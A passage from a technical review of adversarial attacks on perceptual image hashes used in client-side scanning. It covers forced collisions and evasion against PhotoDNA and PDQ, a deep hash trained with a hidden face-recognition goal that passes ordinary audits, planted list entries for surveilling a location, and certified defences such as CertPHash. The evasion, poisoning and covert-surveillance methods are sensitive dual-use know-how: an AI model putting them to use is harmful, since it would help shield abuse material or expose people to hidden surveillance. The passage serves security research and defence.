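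Human review would come too late to stop this. The reviewer would correctly conclude that the protest picture isn't CSAM, but the match would already have revealed the sender's name, which is all the attacker wanted. Requiring several matches would help more. Under Apple's rule, the attacker would have to get about 30 altered pictures into the same account to identify its owner.

An attacker can also get an altered image onto the list, the kind of poisoning Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had described. If that image has the hash of a political picture, every ordinary copy of the picture matches, and nobody has to spread a manipulated version. Prokos and colleagues note that this could censor the picture, identify the people who share it, or frame someone who is likely to send it. On an encrypted service, a match may also reveal the contents of a private message.

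None of these scenarios went beyond paper. The experiments tested only whether an attacker could produce the necessary picture.

### Forced collisions on 30 pairs of photos

To choose thresholds, Prokos and colleagues compared the hashes of 157 clearly different photos. The closest pair was 1,809 apart for PhotoDNA and 92 for PDQ, so they set the thresholds just below, at 1,800 and 90.

The 157 photos are a small sample for this purpose. They form 12,246 pairs, and finding no false matches among them only suggests a rate below about one in 4,000 comparisons. A real list may have hundreds of thousands of entries. The Imperial group measured more false positives for PDQ at a threshold of 90 than any operator could handle, so a PDQ collision that only just passes this threshold is weak evidence about a real service.

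The main experiment used 30 random pairs of ImageNet photos. In each pair, the researchers altered one photo so that its hash would match the other's.

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline threshold | 1,800 | 90 |
| Pairs that reached it | 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Distance in an example at the loose threshold | 1,720 | 86 |
| Distance in an example at a strict threshold | 342 | 38 |
| Time per attack | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |

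In the loose examples, a kayak matches a toilet bowl under PhotoDNA, and a boy matches a shark under PDQ. The PhotoDNA numbers differ by an average of about 12 in the loose example and 2.4 in the strict one. The strict PDQ example has 38 mismatched bits, well within the threshold of 70 that the Imperial group considered typical. Forced collisions on PDQ are therefore possible at realistic thresholds too, but the study gives no success rate that accounts for how the picture looks.

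The PhotoDNA success rate is uncertain. Prokos and colleagues report 17 of 30 pairs (57%) in the main text and in their conference slides. But when they compare several versions of the attack, also on 30 pairs, the success rates range from 83% to 90%, or 25 to 27 pairs. They don't explain the difference. The small sample also allows only a rough estimate, since 17 successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

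This hardly matters in the political scenario, because the attacker needs only one suitable picture and can choose among many. If each attempt independently has a 57% chance of success, five attempts have a more than 98% chance of producing at least one collision.

The two hashes differed more clearly in image quality. According to the researchers, the PhotoDNA pictures were only slightly degraded even at very small distances. The PDQ pictures became much noisier as the distance shrank. In one series, the distance fell from 120 bits to 88, then 38, then zero, by which point the noise was severe. All 30 PDQ attacks could reach an exact collision if they ran for long enough, with similar damage to the picture.

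The researchers reported the total size of each change but did not ask viewers what they noticed. For the most successful version of each attack, the average change at the baseline threshold was 42.8 for PhotoDNA and 77.6 for PDQ. If the pictures measured 400 by 400 pixels, as a remark in the paper suggests, and colour values ran from 0 to 1, these totals correspond to about 0.06 and 0.11 on the scale that the Imperial group used, or about 16 and 29 of the 256 brightness steps. Both are large compared with the faint changes in the Darmstadt evasion attack.

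Like the Darmstadt team, the researchers did not test whether their collisions would survive recompression by a messaging service. One illustrated PhotoDNA collision has a distance of 1,788, only 12 below the threshold, so a slight change in the hash could break the match. The example at 342 has a far larger margin. With PDQ, an attacker would have to add much more visible noise to get the same margin.

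The study's own test of benign edits doesn't help much in judging this, because some of its results are hard to believe. The study reports that PDQ, at a threshold of 90 bits, found only 54% of matches among lightly compressed photos. But when Madden and colleagues compressed photos, hardly any PDQ hashes changed by even 10% of their bits, and a 90-bit threshold allows up to 35% to change. The study also reports that PDQ found 99% of matches after crops that removed 70 or 80% of the picture, which is surprising because a PDQ hash describes the picture as a whole. The study may have counted matches in an unusual way.

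In the evasion attack, the researchers altered a photo of a boat until its PhotoDNA hash was more than 4,000 away from the original's, though the boat was still easy to recognise. The attack used only yes-or-no answers about whether the picture still matched. The researchers report no success rate for it.

### Why PDQ resisted better

Prokos and colleagues call PDQ "somewhat more robust" to forced collisions than PhotoDNA. The claim makes sense only in terms of image quality. The attacker had to change the pictures almost twice as much for PDQ, and getting well below the PDQ threshold ruined them. By success rate, PDQ seems less robust, since the attack reached the threshold for all 30 pairs.

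The PDQ attack degraded images more than the PhotoDNA attack did, even though it had to remove a smaller share of the distance between hashes. The PDQ hashes of two unrelated photos differ in 128 bits on average, so reaching the threshold of 90 means removing about 30% of the distance. In one illustrated PhotoDNA attack, the distance started at 6,162, so reaching the threshold of 1,800 meant removing 71%.

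The researchers attribute the extra noise in the PDQ images to PDQ's coarser response to edits. Suppose one of PhotoDNA's numbers is 130 and the attacker needs it to be 100. If a small edit lowers it to 128, the distance falls by 2, and the attacker knows that the edit helped. A PDQ bit shows no change until it flips, so the attacker has to make larger edits to learn anything, and these leave more noise in the picture.

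PhotoDNA was easier to attack than PDQ without spoiling the picture, although its hash is more than four times as long, at 1,152 bits to PDQ's 256. The Imperial group thought longer hashes would make attacks harder, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) likewise lists a finer division of the picture, and thus a longer hash, as a possible defence against manipulation. But most of PhotoDNA's extra length goes into recording 144 measurements more precisely, which gives an attacker better feedback. Additional independent measurements would give the attacker more to get right.

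PDQ's coarse output is also an advantage only against attackers who learn from the hash. An attacker who uses the published formula can calculate how close each bit is to flipping. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer did this with pHash, the basis for Facebook's PDQ, and forced exact collisions in 97.3% of attempts on pHash's 256-bit version.

### Publishing an attack on hashes in use

Prokos and colleagues first released their study in November 2021, about a year before Apple dropped its plan. The decision to publish was difficult because companies were using both hashes to find images of child abuse. The researchers assumed that PhotoDNA's owners kept its design confidential partly out of concern that public analysis would make it less effective.

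The researchers gave two reasons for going ahead. The first was the long-standing argument in security research that a system that depends on a secret design is fragile, and that outsiders must examine it to find its faults. The second, more specific reason was that governments and companies were considering these hashes for encrypted services, where a forced collision could expose private messages. The researchers judged that the public needed to know about this risk before anyone built such a system, and that the benefit outweighed the short-term harm.

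The researchers did not publish PhotoDNA's confidential design, and disclosed confidential details only where the results required it. Their experiments used a program that others had extracted from forensic software and leaked. They informed Facebook and Microsoft. They shared the attack code with reviewers but not with the public because, according to the study's appendix, someone could adapt it for use against real systems.

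The argument about encrypted services is strong for forced collisions, which do the most damage there, but weaker for evasion, which also helps offenders on the ordinary servers that already use PhotoDNA. The researchers did not weigh the two separately. In their favour, the leaked program was already circulating, and the Imperial group had published evasion results for PDQ and other hashes.

### Does the weakness come from neural networks?

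The experiments initially seem to favour hand-designed hashes. NeuralHash collisions that matched all 96 bits left most pictures in good condition, while the attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ took hours and usually produced only a near-match. Methods made for neural networks also didn't transfer easily to PhotoDNA and PDQ. Prokos and colleagues trained a network with NeuralHash's architecture to imitate each hash, then attacked the imitation. None of the resulting pictures worked against the real PhotoDNA or PDQ, because the imitations were too inaccurate.

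But much of PhotoDNA's apparent resistance came from the attackers not knowing its formula. Deryck and colleagues later worked out the formula for the same, unchanged PhotoDNA, and it is differentiable after all. It is also piecewise linear, so small changes to a picture change the output proportionally as long as the picture stays within one piece. They could therefore calculate gradients instead of estimating them, and their attacks produced exact collisions without taking hours.

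Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already called hand-designed hashes "just as vulnerable" as deep ones. Their success rates support this, but attacks on the hand-designed hashes needed pixel changes at least five times as large. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Atkscopes* that one general method could produce both evasions and forced collisions on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

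Prokos and colleagues attribute the weakness to the tolerance of small image changes that any perceptual hash needs to be useful. They also point to a warning in PDQ's own specification against expecting it to resist attackers. In their view, a neural network only reduces the computation needed to find a false match, because it supplies gradients.

One advantage of a neural network is that its designers can retrain it, whereas the designers of a fixed formula would have to change the formula itself. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) argues that techniques for protecting neural networks could force attackers to distort pictures more when targeting hashes like NeuralHash, but would not work for algorithms like PDQ, which use a fixed formula.

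Repairing the hash by retraining the network or changing the formula produces different hashes, so someone has to recompute every entry on the list from the original images. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer observed that services usually keep the hash they first chose, sometimes because they no longer have access to those images.

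## Matches planted by whoever trains the hash or supplies the list

In a forced collision, an outsider alters an innocent image until it matches the list, then has to get that image to a victim. Someone who trains the hash or supplies entries for the list doesn't need to alter the innocent image, and can even cause matches on photos that haven't been taken yet. Hal Abelson and co-authors had argued that client-side scanning can be abused as well as evaded, and two studies measured how far insiders could take such abuse.

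Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a deep hash that finds copies of images and also recognises one chosen person. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, kept the hash unchanged and added entries to the list so that photos of a chosen place would match.

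| Attack | What the attacker alters | What matches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forced collision | An innocent image | That image and close copies of it |
| Dual-purpose hash | The network and one listed image | New photos of one person |
| Planted list entries | About 1,000 listed images | New photos of one place |

Both studies assume the attacker can see the matching pictures. This could happen if a law required services to send every match to a government agency, or if an employee passed the pictures on.

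### Two training goals in one network

The first study comes from the Imperial College group that had evaded Yokoo's competition-winning model, and it uses the same model design. In contrastive training, what a network learns depends on which images count as the same picture. For copy detection, only edited versions of one picture count. The researchers added photos of people and used different rules for which of those count as the same.

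Suppose the target is Anna and one of the other people is Ben. Any two photos of Anna count as the same picture, so the network learns to give them similar codes. Two photos of Ben count as different pictures, so the network learns to keep them apart. Without the rule for Ben, the network might learn to recognise everyone or to match every face to Anna, and an auditor could easily notice either. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors,

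L = (1 − w)·L_copy + w·L_face,

where w sets how much the hidden goal counts.

The training data were a million pictures from Facebook's 2021 challenge, 100 photos of the target, and photos of 1,000 other people. Jain and colleagues trained ten such networks, each with a different target, and ten ordinary networks for comparison. The table gives the median results.

| Test | Ordinary networks | Dual-purpose networks |
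|---|---|---|
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Reported copies that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of any other person found | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Other people's photos wrongly matched to the target | 5.7 per million | 82.7 per million |

The hidden function barely reduced copy-detection performance. It also still worked when the network's output was converted into a 256-bit hash, finding 66.2% of the target's new photos. With only 25 training photos of the target, the share fell to 34.7%. A single network trained to recognise all ten targets found 51.3%.

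A stricter matching threshold weakened the official function, finding edited copies, more than the hidden one, finding photos of the target. At the strictest setting, the share of edited copies found fell from 49.3% to 32.3%, but the share of the target's photos found fell only from 67.2% to 65.5%. Training had given the target's photos such similar hashes that they remained within even a small distance of each other.

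In the test, about half of the photos that matched the target showed that person. The proportion would be lower in practice, because any one person appears in a tiny share of the pictures people send. The group's earlier study used a figure of 4.5 billion pictures a day. At that volume, 82.7 wrong matches per million would amount to about 370,000 a day if every picture showed a person. The real number would be lower, but the attacker would probably have to sort the matches with ordinary face recognition software, and the wrong matches would expose many strangers' photos.

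### Activating the hidden function

The network can flag the target's photos only if the list contains a code close to theirs. Adding 100 portraits to a list of illegal images would reveal the plan, but Jain and colleagues found that adding a single code, the average of the 100 portraits' codes, worked almost as well as adding all 100.

They then used the Darmstadt collision attack to give this code to an image that would look as if it belonged on the list. They used photos of dogs in place of illegal images, and the altered versions had a median SSIM of 0.98. The attack therefore includes a forced collision, but it alters the listed image, as in the poisoning Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had described.

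### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss it

A standard test measures how many edited copies a hash finds and how many unrelated images it wrongly matches. The dual-purpose networks passed the first part, as the table shows. To test for wrong matches, the researchers compared 1.43 million ImageNet photos with a list of a million images. The ordinary networks flagged 2,873 photos per million and the dual-purpose ones 2,774. Adding the target's photos to the list raised the dual-purpose networks' rate by only 0.3 per million.

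An auditor who suspected face recognition and tested a network on random people would be misled too, because the dual-purpose networks recognised strangers slightly less often than the ordinary ones. Jain and colleagues also compared the average activity in one layer of a network for ordinary pictures and for strangers' faces, and saw no obvious difference. This is weaker evidence, because a determined auditor could do much more than look at averages.

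The researchers do not claim that the hidden function is undetectable. Anyone who hashes photos of a targeted person will see that they match far too often. An auditor could test several photos of each of a few thousand likely targets, such as journalists and opposition politicians. The study did not try this, but a match rate near 67% would stand out against the usual 1%. The test would still miss a target nobody thought to include, such as a private individual.

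A hash with a fixed, published formula, such as PDQ, leaves much less room for a hidden goal. Jain and colleagues thought hiding one there would be harder but not impossible.

### Photos of a chosen place

Hooda and colleagues assumed that the hash was trained honestly but that whoever supplied the list entries was dishonest. Their attacker is a government that wants to see photos taken at a particular location, such as a room where a journalist meets informants. Planted list entries would let it obtain such photos from any phone that scans its owner's pictures.

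One entry would not be enough, because moving the camera changes most hashes too much. The attacker instead collects photos of the place, simulates other viewpoints, and looks for a limited set U of codes that matches as many of the photos as possible. In symbols, the attacker chooses U to maximise

the share of photos I for which d(h(I), u) < T for at least one u in U,

where T is the matching threshold. This resembles placing a fixed number of phone masts so that as many homes as possible have reception. Each code then goes onto the list by way of an altered illegal-looking image, unless the attacker can force the organisation that keeps the list to insert the codes directly.

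The main experiment added 1,000 entries to a list of 500,000, or 0.2%. It tested PDQ at a threshold of about 75 of 256 bits, and SSCD-Hash, a 256-bit deep hash, at about 23 bits. These thresholds were chosen so that roughly 0.2% of unrelated photos would match.

| Place | Photos flagged, SSCD-Hash | Photos flagged, PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 44.5% | 18.3% |
| Room 2 | 77.3% | 42.4% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 20.9% | 23.8% |
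| Lennon Wall, Prague | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| Stonehenge | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| Average | 36.2% | 23.7% |

The abstract's rate of more than 30% thus fits the average for the deep hash but not for PDQ. The rooms also had an advantage over the landmarks, because the researchers had about 45,000 video frames of each room but only a few hundred Instagram photos of each landmark. They tested the rooms on frames from a second video, which may resemble the first more closely than ordinary photos would.

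An earlier version of the study, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested NeuralHash itself and flagged over 89% of the frames from one room. It planted 5,000 of the list's 100,000 entries and counted hashes as matching if they differed by up to about 9 of 96 bits, a threshold at which 1% of innocent photos matched. The system Apple announced required exact matches, so each planted entry would cover far fewer photos, and the 89% result is weak evidence of how that system would perform.

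Neither set of results shows whether the altered images would have the intended codes, and the 2024 paper does not report how close they came. This matters most for PDQ, because Hooda and colleagues allowed much smaller changes to each image than Prokos and colleagues needed to bring two PDQ hashes within 90 bits. If the altered images did not have the intended codes, the PDQ rates would apply only to an attacker who can insert codes directly.

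### When the planted entries stopped working

The attack lost much of its effect when the scene changed after the attacker had recorded it. Different lighting reduced the share of flagged photos by 34% for SSCD-Hash and 40% for PDQ. Moving the furniture reduced it by 27% for SSCD-Hash and 65% for PDQ. The 27% is an average over two rooms, and the published figures show a fall of about 64% in Room 1 and almost none in Room 2.

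People in the picture were an even greater obstacle. When a person filled a quarter of the frame, the rate for SSCD-Hash fell from 65% to 22%, and above 35% it fell to zero. The attacker had recorded an empty room, so anyone in the frame hid the background that the entries were meant to match. A government using this method would miss most close-up portraits and selfies, which are the photos most likely to show who was there.

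Reducing the number of planted entries from 1,000 to 500 lowered the rate for PDQ in Room 2 from 42% to 21%. Choosing 1,000 codes at random from the scene's photos, instead of selecting them carefully, gave a rate of 28%.

Hooda and colleagues argue that the attack would escape notice because it barely changes the number of false matches. On more than 10 million photos of other places, the average false positive rate rose from 0.218% to 0.267% for PDQ and from 0.412% to 0.474% for SSCD-Hash. But these are increases of 22% and 15%, caused by only 0.2% more entries, so each planted entry produced roughly 75 to 110 times as many false matches as an ordinary one. The difference would be smaller in everyday traffic, which contains fewer photos of places, but an operator who could count matches for each entry might well notice it.

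A stricter threshold would suppress the attack but miss most lightly edited copies. The researchers estimated that SSCD-Hash would need a threshold of about 5 bits. It would then find about 10% of these copies, compared with 90% at the threshold an operator would otherwise choose. For PDQ, detection would fall from about 80% to 35%. Tolerance of ordinary edits again helps the attacker, this time by letting each planted entry match more photos.

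### Which safeguard would catch which attack?

In its 2021 threat review, Apple assumed that images other than child sexual abuse material might get onto a list by mistake or through coercion. Its first safeguard was to use only hashes submitted independently by at least two child safety organisations in countries under different governments. An attacker would have to get every altered image onto both lists. This is a serious obstacle to planting 1,000 entries, but a much smaller one for the dual-purpose hash, which needs only one entry. The safeguard also doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

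Apple also promised to publish a root hash, a fingerprint of the encrypted list, with each version of its operating system so that users could compare it with the one on their phone. Since everyone would receive the same signed software, including the hash network, Apple could not quietly give one person a different list or network. These measures would expose a later or selective change, but not an entry or training goal that was there from the start, because a file compromised before release would also have a valid fingerprint.

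Outside auditors were to confirm that the list contained only entries the participating organisations had in common. They would not need to see the images or the raw hashes. The auditors would catch entries that Apple had inserted itself, but would approve any that the organisations had accepted in good faith.

Hooda and colleagues describe two proposals that go further. One, by Thomas and colleagues, gives an auditor access to the hashes, the original images and the system's decisions. The other, by Scheffler and colleagues, lets users verify properties of the list, such as outside approval or the absence of certain entries. Even an auditor who saw every image would have to recognise the subtly altered ones, and Hooda and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Checking that a particular photo is not on the list would not help much if a similar hash on the list could still match it.

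| Safeguard | Against the dual-purpose hash | Against planted list entries |
|---|---|---|
| Entries must come from two jurisdictions | Prevents activation unless one altered image gets onto both lists | Requires about 1,000 altered images on both lists |
| Published fingerprints and identical software | Expose a later or selective change to the network | Expose a later or selective change to the list |
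| Audit of how the list was assembled | Does not examine the network | Catches entries that the organisations did not supply |
| Audit of the original images | Works if the auditor spots the one altered image | Works if the auditor spots altered images among many genuine ones |
| Tests with photos of likely targets | Work if the auditor includes the right person | Work if the auditor includes the right place |

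Apple's requirement of 30 matches would also limit both attacks. At the measured rates, an account would need about 45 photos of the target person, or 100 to 150 of a landmark such as the Lennon Wall or the Leaning Tower, to reach 30 matches. That would protect most strangers and tourists, but not the target's family or someone who lives in the room under surveillance.

Hooda and colleagues consider the list a better target than the hash, because outsiders can inspect a hash on users' phones and an update may remove its hidden function. But an update would probably also remove their planted entries. The altered images would stay in the collection, but a new network would give them new codes, most likely closer to those of the unaltered originals.

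They also suggest adversarial training, which could hinder someone who submits altered images to an honest operator's list. It offers little protection against an attacker who can insert codes into the list directly, and none against one who trains the hash and can skip the adversarial training.

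## Hashes trained to resist manipulation: CertPHash and DINOHash

Two designs from 2025 follow the Darmstadt researchers' suggestion of using adversarial training to make deep hashes harder to attack. DINOHash uses standard adversarial training, so the only way to judge its resistance is to attack it. CertPHash replaces the attack used in training with a calculation that covers every possible change up to a given size, which makes it possible to prove that such changes can't undo a match.

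### DINOHash: from general-purpose features to 96 bits

Singhi, Yadav and colleagues designed DINOHash to trace AI-generated pictures (*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, 2025). A company would register the hash of every picture its image generator produces, and anyone could later check whether a picture came from that generator. An attacker could hide a picture's artificial origin by evading the match, or make a genuine photo look AI-generated by forcing a collision.

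DINOHash builds on DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of the same picture. DINOv2 represents each picture as 768 numbers. Principal component analysis reduces these to 96 numbers that are uncorrelated across the training pictures, and the sign of each number gives one bit of the hash. NeuralHash also uses signs, but it takes them from projections onto random directions, which left many of its bits correlated.

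Singhi and colleagues calculated their false positive rates from the binomial distribution because the rates were too small to measure. The calculation assumes that the 96 bits are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under that assumption, with the paper's example tolerance of 8 differing bits, two unrelated pictures would match about twice in 10^18 comparisons.

Assuming that a hash's bits are independent is risky, because different ImageNet pictures shared a NeuralHash code far more often than they would if its bits were independent. DINOHash's bits are probably more independent, but the analysis removes correlations only on average, so similar pictures, such as portraits, could still have similar hashes.

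To test benign edits, the researchers imitated a screenshot by cropping a fifth of the picture from each side, which leaves 36% of its area, and strongly compressing the rest. They then changed the brightness, contrast or sharpness. DINOHash's bit accuracy, the share of bits that stay the same, was on average 12% higher than that of existing hashes and watermarks, including NeuralHash, which had performed poorly on much smaller crops.

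### Training against an attack

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack looks for the small change that alters a picture's hash the most, and the training then adjusts the network to undo the damage. Singhi and colleagues first tried to minimise

the largest possible ‖H(x′) − H(x)‖ for any x′ close to x,

where H is the hash being trained, x the original picture and x′ the altered one. The network soon produced the same hash for every picture. This satisfies the formula perfectly, since a hash that never changes can't be evaded, but it makes the hash useless.

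Training compares the altered picture's hash with H_orig(x), the hash from a frozen copy of the original network. Because the frozen copy gives different pictures different hashes, the new network must learn to do so too. A second term, with a much larger weight, trains the network to reproduce the original hashes of unaltered pictures. During training, the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

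Singhi and colleagues believed they were the first to train a deep perceptual hash adversarially. The general idea was older, as *ARIA* (2022) had already presented a defence against white-box attacks for networks that trace images to their source. Making a network resistant to attacks doesn't have to make its features worse. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned a general-purpose image network against attacks and found that it became better at judging how similar two pictures look.

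### Does training alone stop an attacker who knows the network?

According to Singhi and colleagues, adversarial training alone makes evasion and forced collisions "extremely difficult", even for an attacker with full access to the network's parameters. The workshop paper *DINOHash* describes the model's public release, which makes such access easy to get.

The evidence for the claim is one small table of white-box attacks.

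| Largest change to any colour value | DINOHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| 8 steps | 64.8% | 0.0% |

The table doesn't name its measure, but the figures are presumably bit accuracies. If so, the attack flipped practically every bit of NeuralHash and only 34 to 36 of DINOHash's 96 bits. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't prevent evasion. Unrelated pictures agree in about 50% of their bits, so 62% agreement is a weak match. A threshold of 36 differing bits would catch roughly half of the attacked pictures, but it would also match about 1% of unrelated pairs. In a registry of 1,000 pictures, an unrelated picture would have about ten false matches. If the percentages instead show how many pictures still matched after the attack, more than a third of the attacks succeeded, which doesn't fit "extremely difficult" either.

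The figures also can't show the worst case. An attacker who may change each value by 8 steps can use any change that stays within 4, so the larger limit should never leave more bits intact. The search at 8 steps must have missed better attacks. The paper's separate detector for AI-generated images, also trained adversarially, has a similar problem. Its accuracy was 64.4% on unaltered pictures and 84.5% on attacked ones, so an attacker could have done better by leaving the pictures alone. Both results suggest that the attacks were too weak to test the defence properly. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later reported an average evasion rate of 98.6% in a white-box test of eight hashes, including DINOHash.

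The paper reports no attempt to force a collision on DINOHash, so its claim to resist collisions has no direct support. A collision is harder than evasion, but an attacker who could choose from about 20,000 registered hashes, as in the Darmstadt study, would find one only about 29 bits from their own image's hash. If the system accepted matches within 8 bits, the attacker would need to flip only 21 of those bits. It is not known whether DINOHash's training prevents this.

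A longer hash might help. Singhi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as they increased the number of bits. They argue that an attacker has to change at least half of the bits, but the attacker only needs to change enough to exceed the matching threshold. The developers' model page, proteus-photos' *DINOHash*, now lists a 512-bit version as the flagship, and the 96-bit results don't apply to it.

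The paper doesn't compare the hash's performance on benign edits before and after adversarial training, so we don't know whether the training made it worse. The detector's average accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 71.1% to 64.4% after adversarial training.

### How a proof covers every small change

A hash that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable to a change the attack didn't find. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a method that doesn't search for such changes. It gives each pixel a range of values and calculates the range of hashes that could result. If even the most distant hash in that range still matches the original, no change within the pixel ranges can evade the hash.

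Consider a single neuron that takes two pixel values, a and b, and outputs

max(0, 3a − 2b − 0.5).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the output is 0.6. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the output is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, and highest when a is as large and b as small as possible.

| | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest case | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
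| Highest case | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The output can't change by more than 0.5. If this neuron were the whole hash and the matching threshold were 0.6, the original image would be certified against every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, making 0.1 a certified radius. With a threshold of 0.4, the proof would fail.

In a larger network, interval bound propagation uses the ranges from one layer as the inputs to the next. It is fast, but it treats the ranges as independent even when they come from the same pixel. If two neurons both output a, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors add up from layer to layer until the calculated range is too wide to prove anything. CertPHash therefore also uses linear bounds, which express each neuron's limits as formulas in the input pixels. These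 take longer to compute but usually give narrower ranges.

A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. It may only mean that the calculated range is wider than the true one.

### Training for narrow ranges

Ordinary networks have large weights that widen the ranges quickly. CertPHash includes the calculated worst case in its training goal, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. In the example, lowering the weights from 3 and 2 to 1 and 0.5 would reduce the largest possible movement from 0.5 to 0.15. But it would also make the output depend less on the picture, so different pictures would be harder to tell apart.

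The network learns to imitate an existing hash. For each training picture, its target is the hash that PhotoDNA, for example, gives the unedited version. Yang and colleagues minimise

L = L_evasion + λ·L_collision + μ·L_func.

The first term is an upper bound on how far the hash of a slightly altered picture can be from its target. The researchers also apply random benign edits, such as rotation, cropping, mirroring and compression, so the network learns to tolerate them. The second term is max(0, Δ − d), where Δ is the matching threshold and d is a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different pictures after alteration. It penalises the network when the two hashes could come close enough to match. The third term keeps the ranges stable early in training, while the permitted change grows from zero to its final size. After that, the third term disappears. The weights λ and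 μ set how much the second and third terms count.

### Certified resistance to evasion

An image has certified evasion resistance for changes up to a given size if the proof shows that no such change can push its hash beyond the matching threshold. The certified no-evasion rate is the share of test images for which this proof succeeds.

Yang and colleagues tested the networks on 10,000 everyday photos from COCO, a public collection, after shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels. The networks imitated PhotoDNA, with a matching threshold of 1,800. The columns show the largest change to any colour value, in brightness steps.

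| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 8 steps | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, 1 step | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash, 2 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.14% |
| CertPHash, 8 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, a CertPHash network that imitated PDQ reached 100% up to 4 steps and 99.90% at 8. The researchers also tested limits on the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. CertPHash networks trained for a total change of 0.15 reached 100% on both collections at every size tested, up to 0.2. A total change of 0.2 averages less than half a brightness step per colour value across a COCO picture, so this guarantee covers much smaller changes than the one for 8 steps.

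The proofs are an advance on testing with attacks, but their value depends on the matching threshold. A network that gave every picture the same hash would also score 100%. Yang and colleagues took their thresholds from attacks on the original PhotoDNA and PDQ, but an imitation of either hash may place different pictures closer together than the original does. They measured false positives at the threshold that best separated the test pictures, which may not be the threshold used in the proofs.

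In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues later tested PDQ-based versions of CertPHash and found that many hash bits had the same value for most photos. Their figures imply that different photos differed in at most about 64 of 256 bits on average. CertPHash uses a matching threshold of 90 bits for PDQ, so the average pair of different photos would count as a match.

### What the collision certificate proves

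For collisions, Yang and colleagues ran the calculation backwards. They started with all the hashes that would match a given test image and calculated a region that must contain every picture with such a hash. If the regions for two test images don't overlap, no picture can match both, and the pair is certified as collision-resistant. The calculation was too demanding for large networks, so they ran it only on the handwritten digits, with a four-layer network that imitated PDQ.

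The certified no-collision rate was 98.25% when hashes within a distance of 1 counted as a match, 95.72% within 20, and 95.41% within 90. The networks with ordinary and adversarial training scored 0% at all three distances.

The certificate shows that no picture can match both the original and the target. This is narrower than resistance to forced collisions, because an attacker's picture has to match the target but doesn't have to keep matching the picture it came from. The certificate becomes useful when combined with the proof against evasion. If a slightly altered picture is certain to match its original, it can't also match the target.

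However, the researchers searched only within 96 brightness steps of each test image. Where one digit has a white stroke, another usually has black background, a difference of about 255 steps. Two regions that each extend 96 steps could therefore hardly ever overlap, whichever network computed the hashes, yet two of the networks scored 0%. The published description is probably incomplete, so it is hard to say what the 95% proves.

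The evasion proof gives a simpler guarantee against collisions. If a change of up to 8 steps can't move a hash by more than 1,800, it can't create a match with a listed hash originally more than 3,600 away. Yang and colleagues don't report how many pairs of photos have hashes that far apart.

### Changes the certificate doesn't cover

CertPHash's certificate covers only edits that change each pixel by no more than a set amount, called the certified radius, and many ordinary edits exceed it. Rotating or cropping a picture moves its contents, so a pixel at the border between a dark object and a bright sky can change by 100 steps or more, far beyond a radius of 8 steps. CertPHash learns from examples to tolerate rotation and cropping, but that tolerance is not proven. The certificate also covers only small changes to the original image, so an attacker can get around it by cropping the picture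 first and then adding an adversarial change.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes larger than the proven size. Eight steps is about 0.03 on the Imperial group's scale, less than a third of the 0.10 that the group allowed its attackers. Yang and colleagues attacked their networks with changes beyond the proven size, using white-box methods based on the Darmstadt study. The table shows attack success rates on the COCO photos.

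| Training | Evasion, about 9 steps | Forced collision, about 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 89.75% |
| Adversarial, 8 steps | 68.80% | 21.73% |
| CertPHash, 1 step | 54.57% | 37.48% |
| CertPHash, 8 steps | 1.01% | 18.69% |

The last network resisted evasion very well at 9 steps, but that is barely more than the 8 for which the proof already ruled out evasion. We can infer little from this about an attacker who accepts more visible changes. Sun and colleagues found an average evasion rate of 98.6% in their test, which apparently included two versions of CertPHash.

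In the collision test, the changes were about three times the size CertPHash is proven to resist, and it did only slightly better than adversarial training. Nearly one attempt in five still succeeded, so an attacker who can choose freely among photos would need about 160 attempts to produce 30 collisions, compared with about 33 against the ordinary network.

### Benign edits and illicit images

To compare tolerance of benign edits, Yang and colleagues used the ROC-AUC. This score is the probability that a picture's hash is closer to that of its own edited copy than to that of another edited picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over 16 kinds of edit, the averages on COCO were:

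| Hash | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| CertPHash | 0.98 |
| PhotoDNA | 0.93 |
| PDQ | 0.92 |
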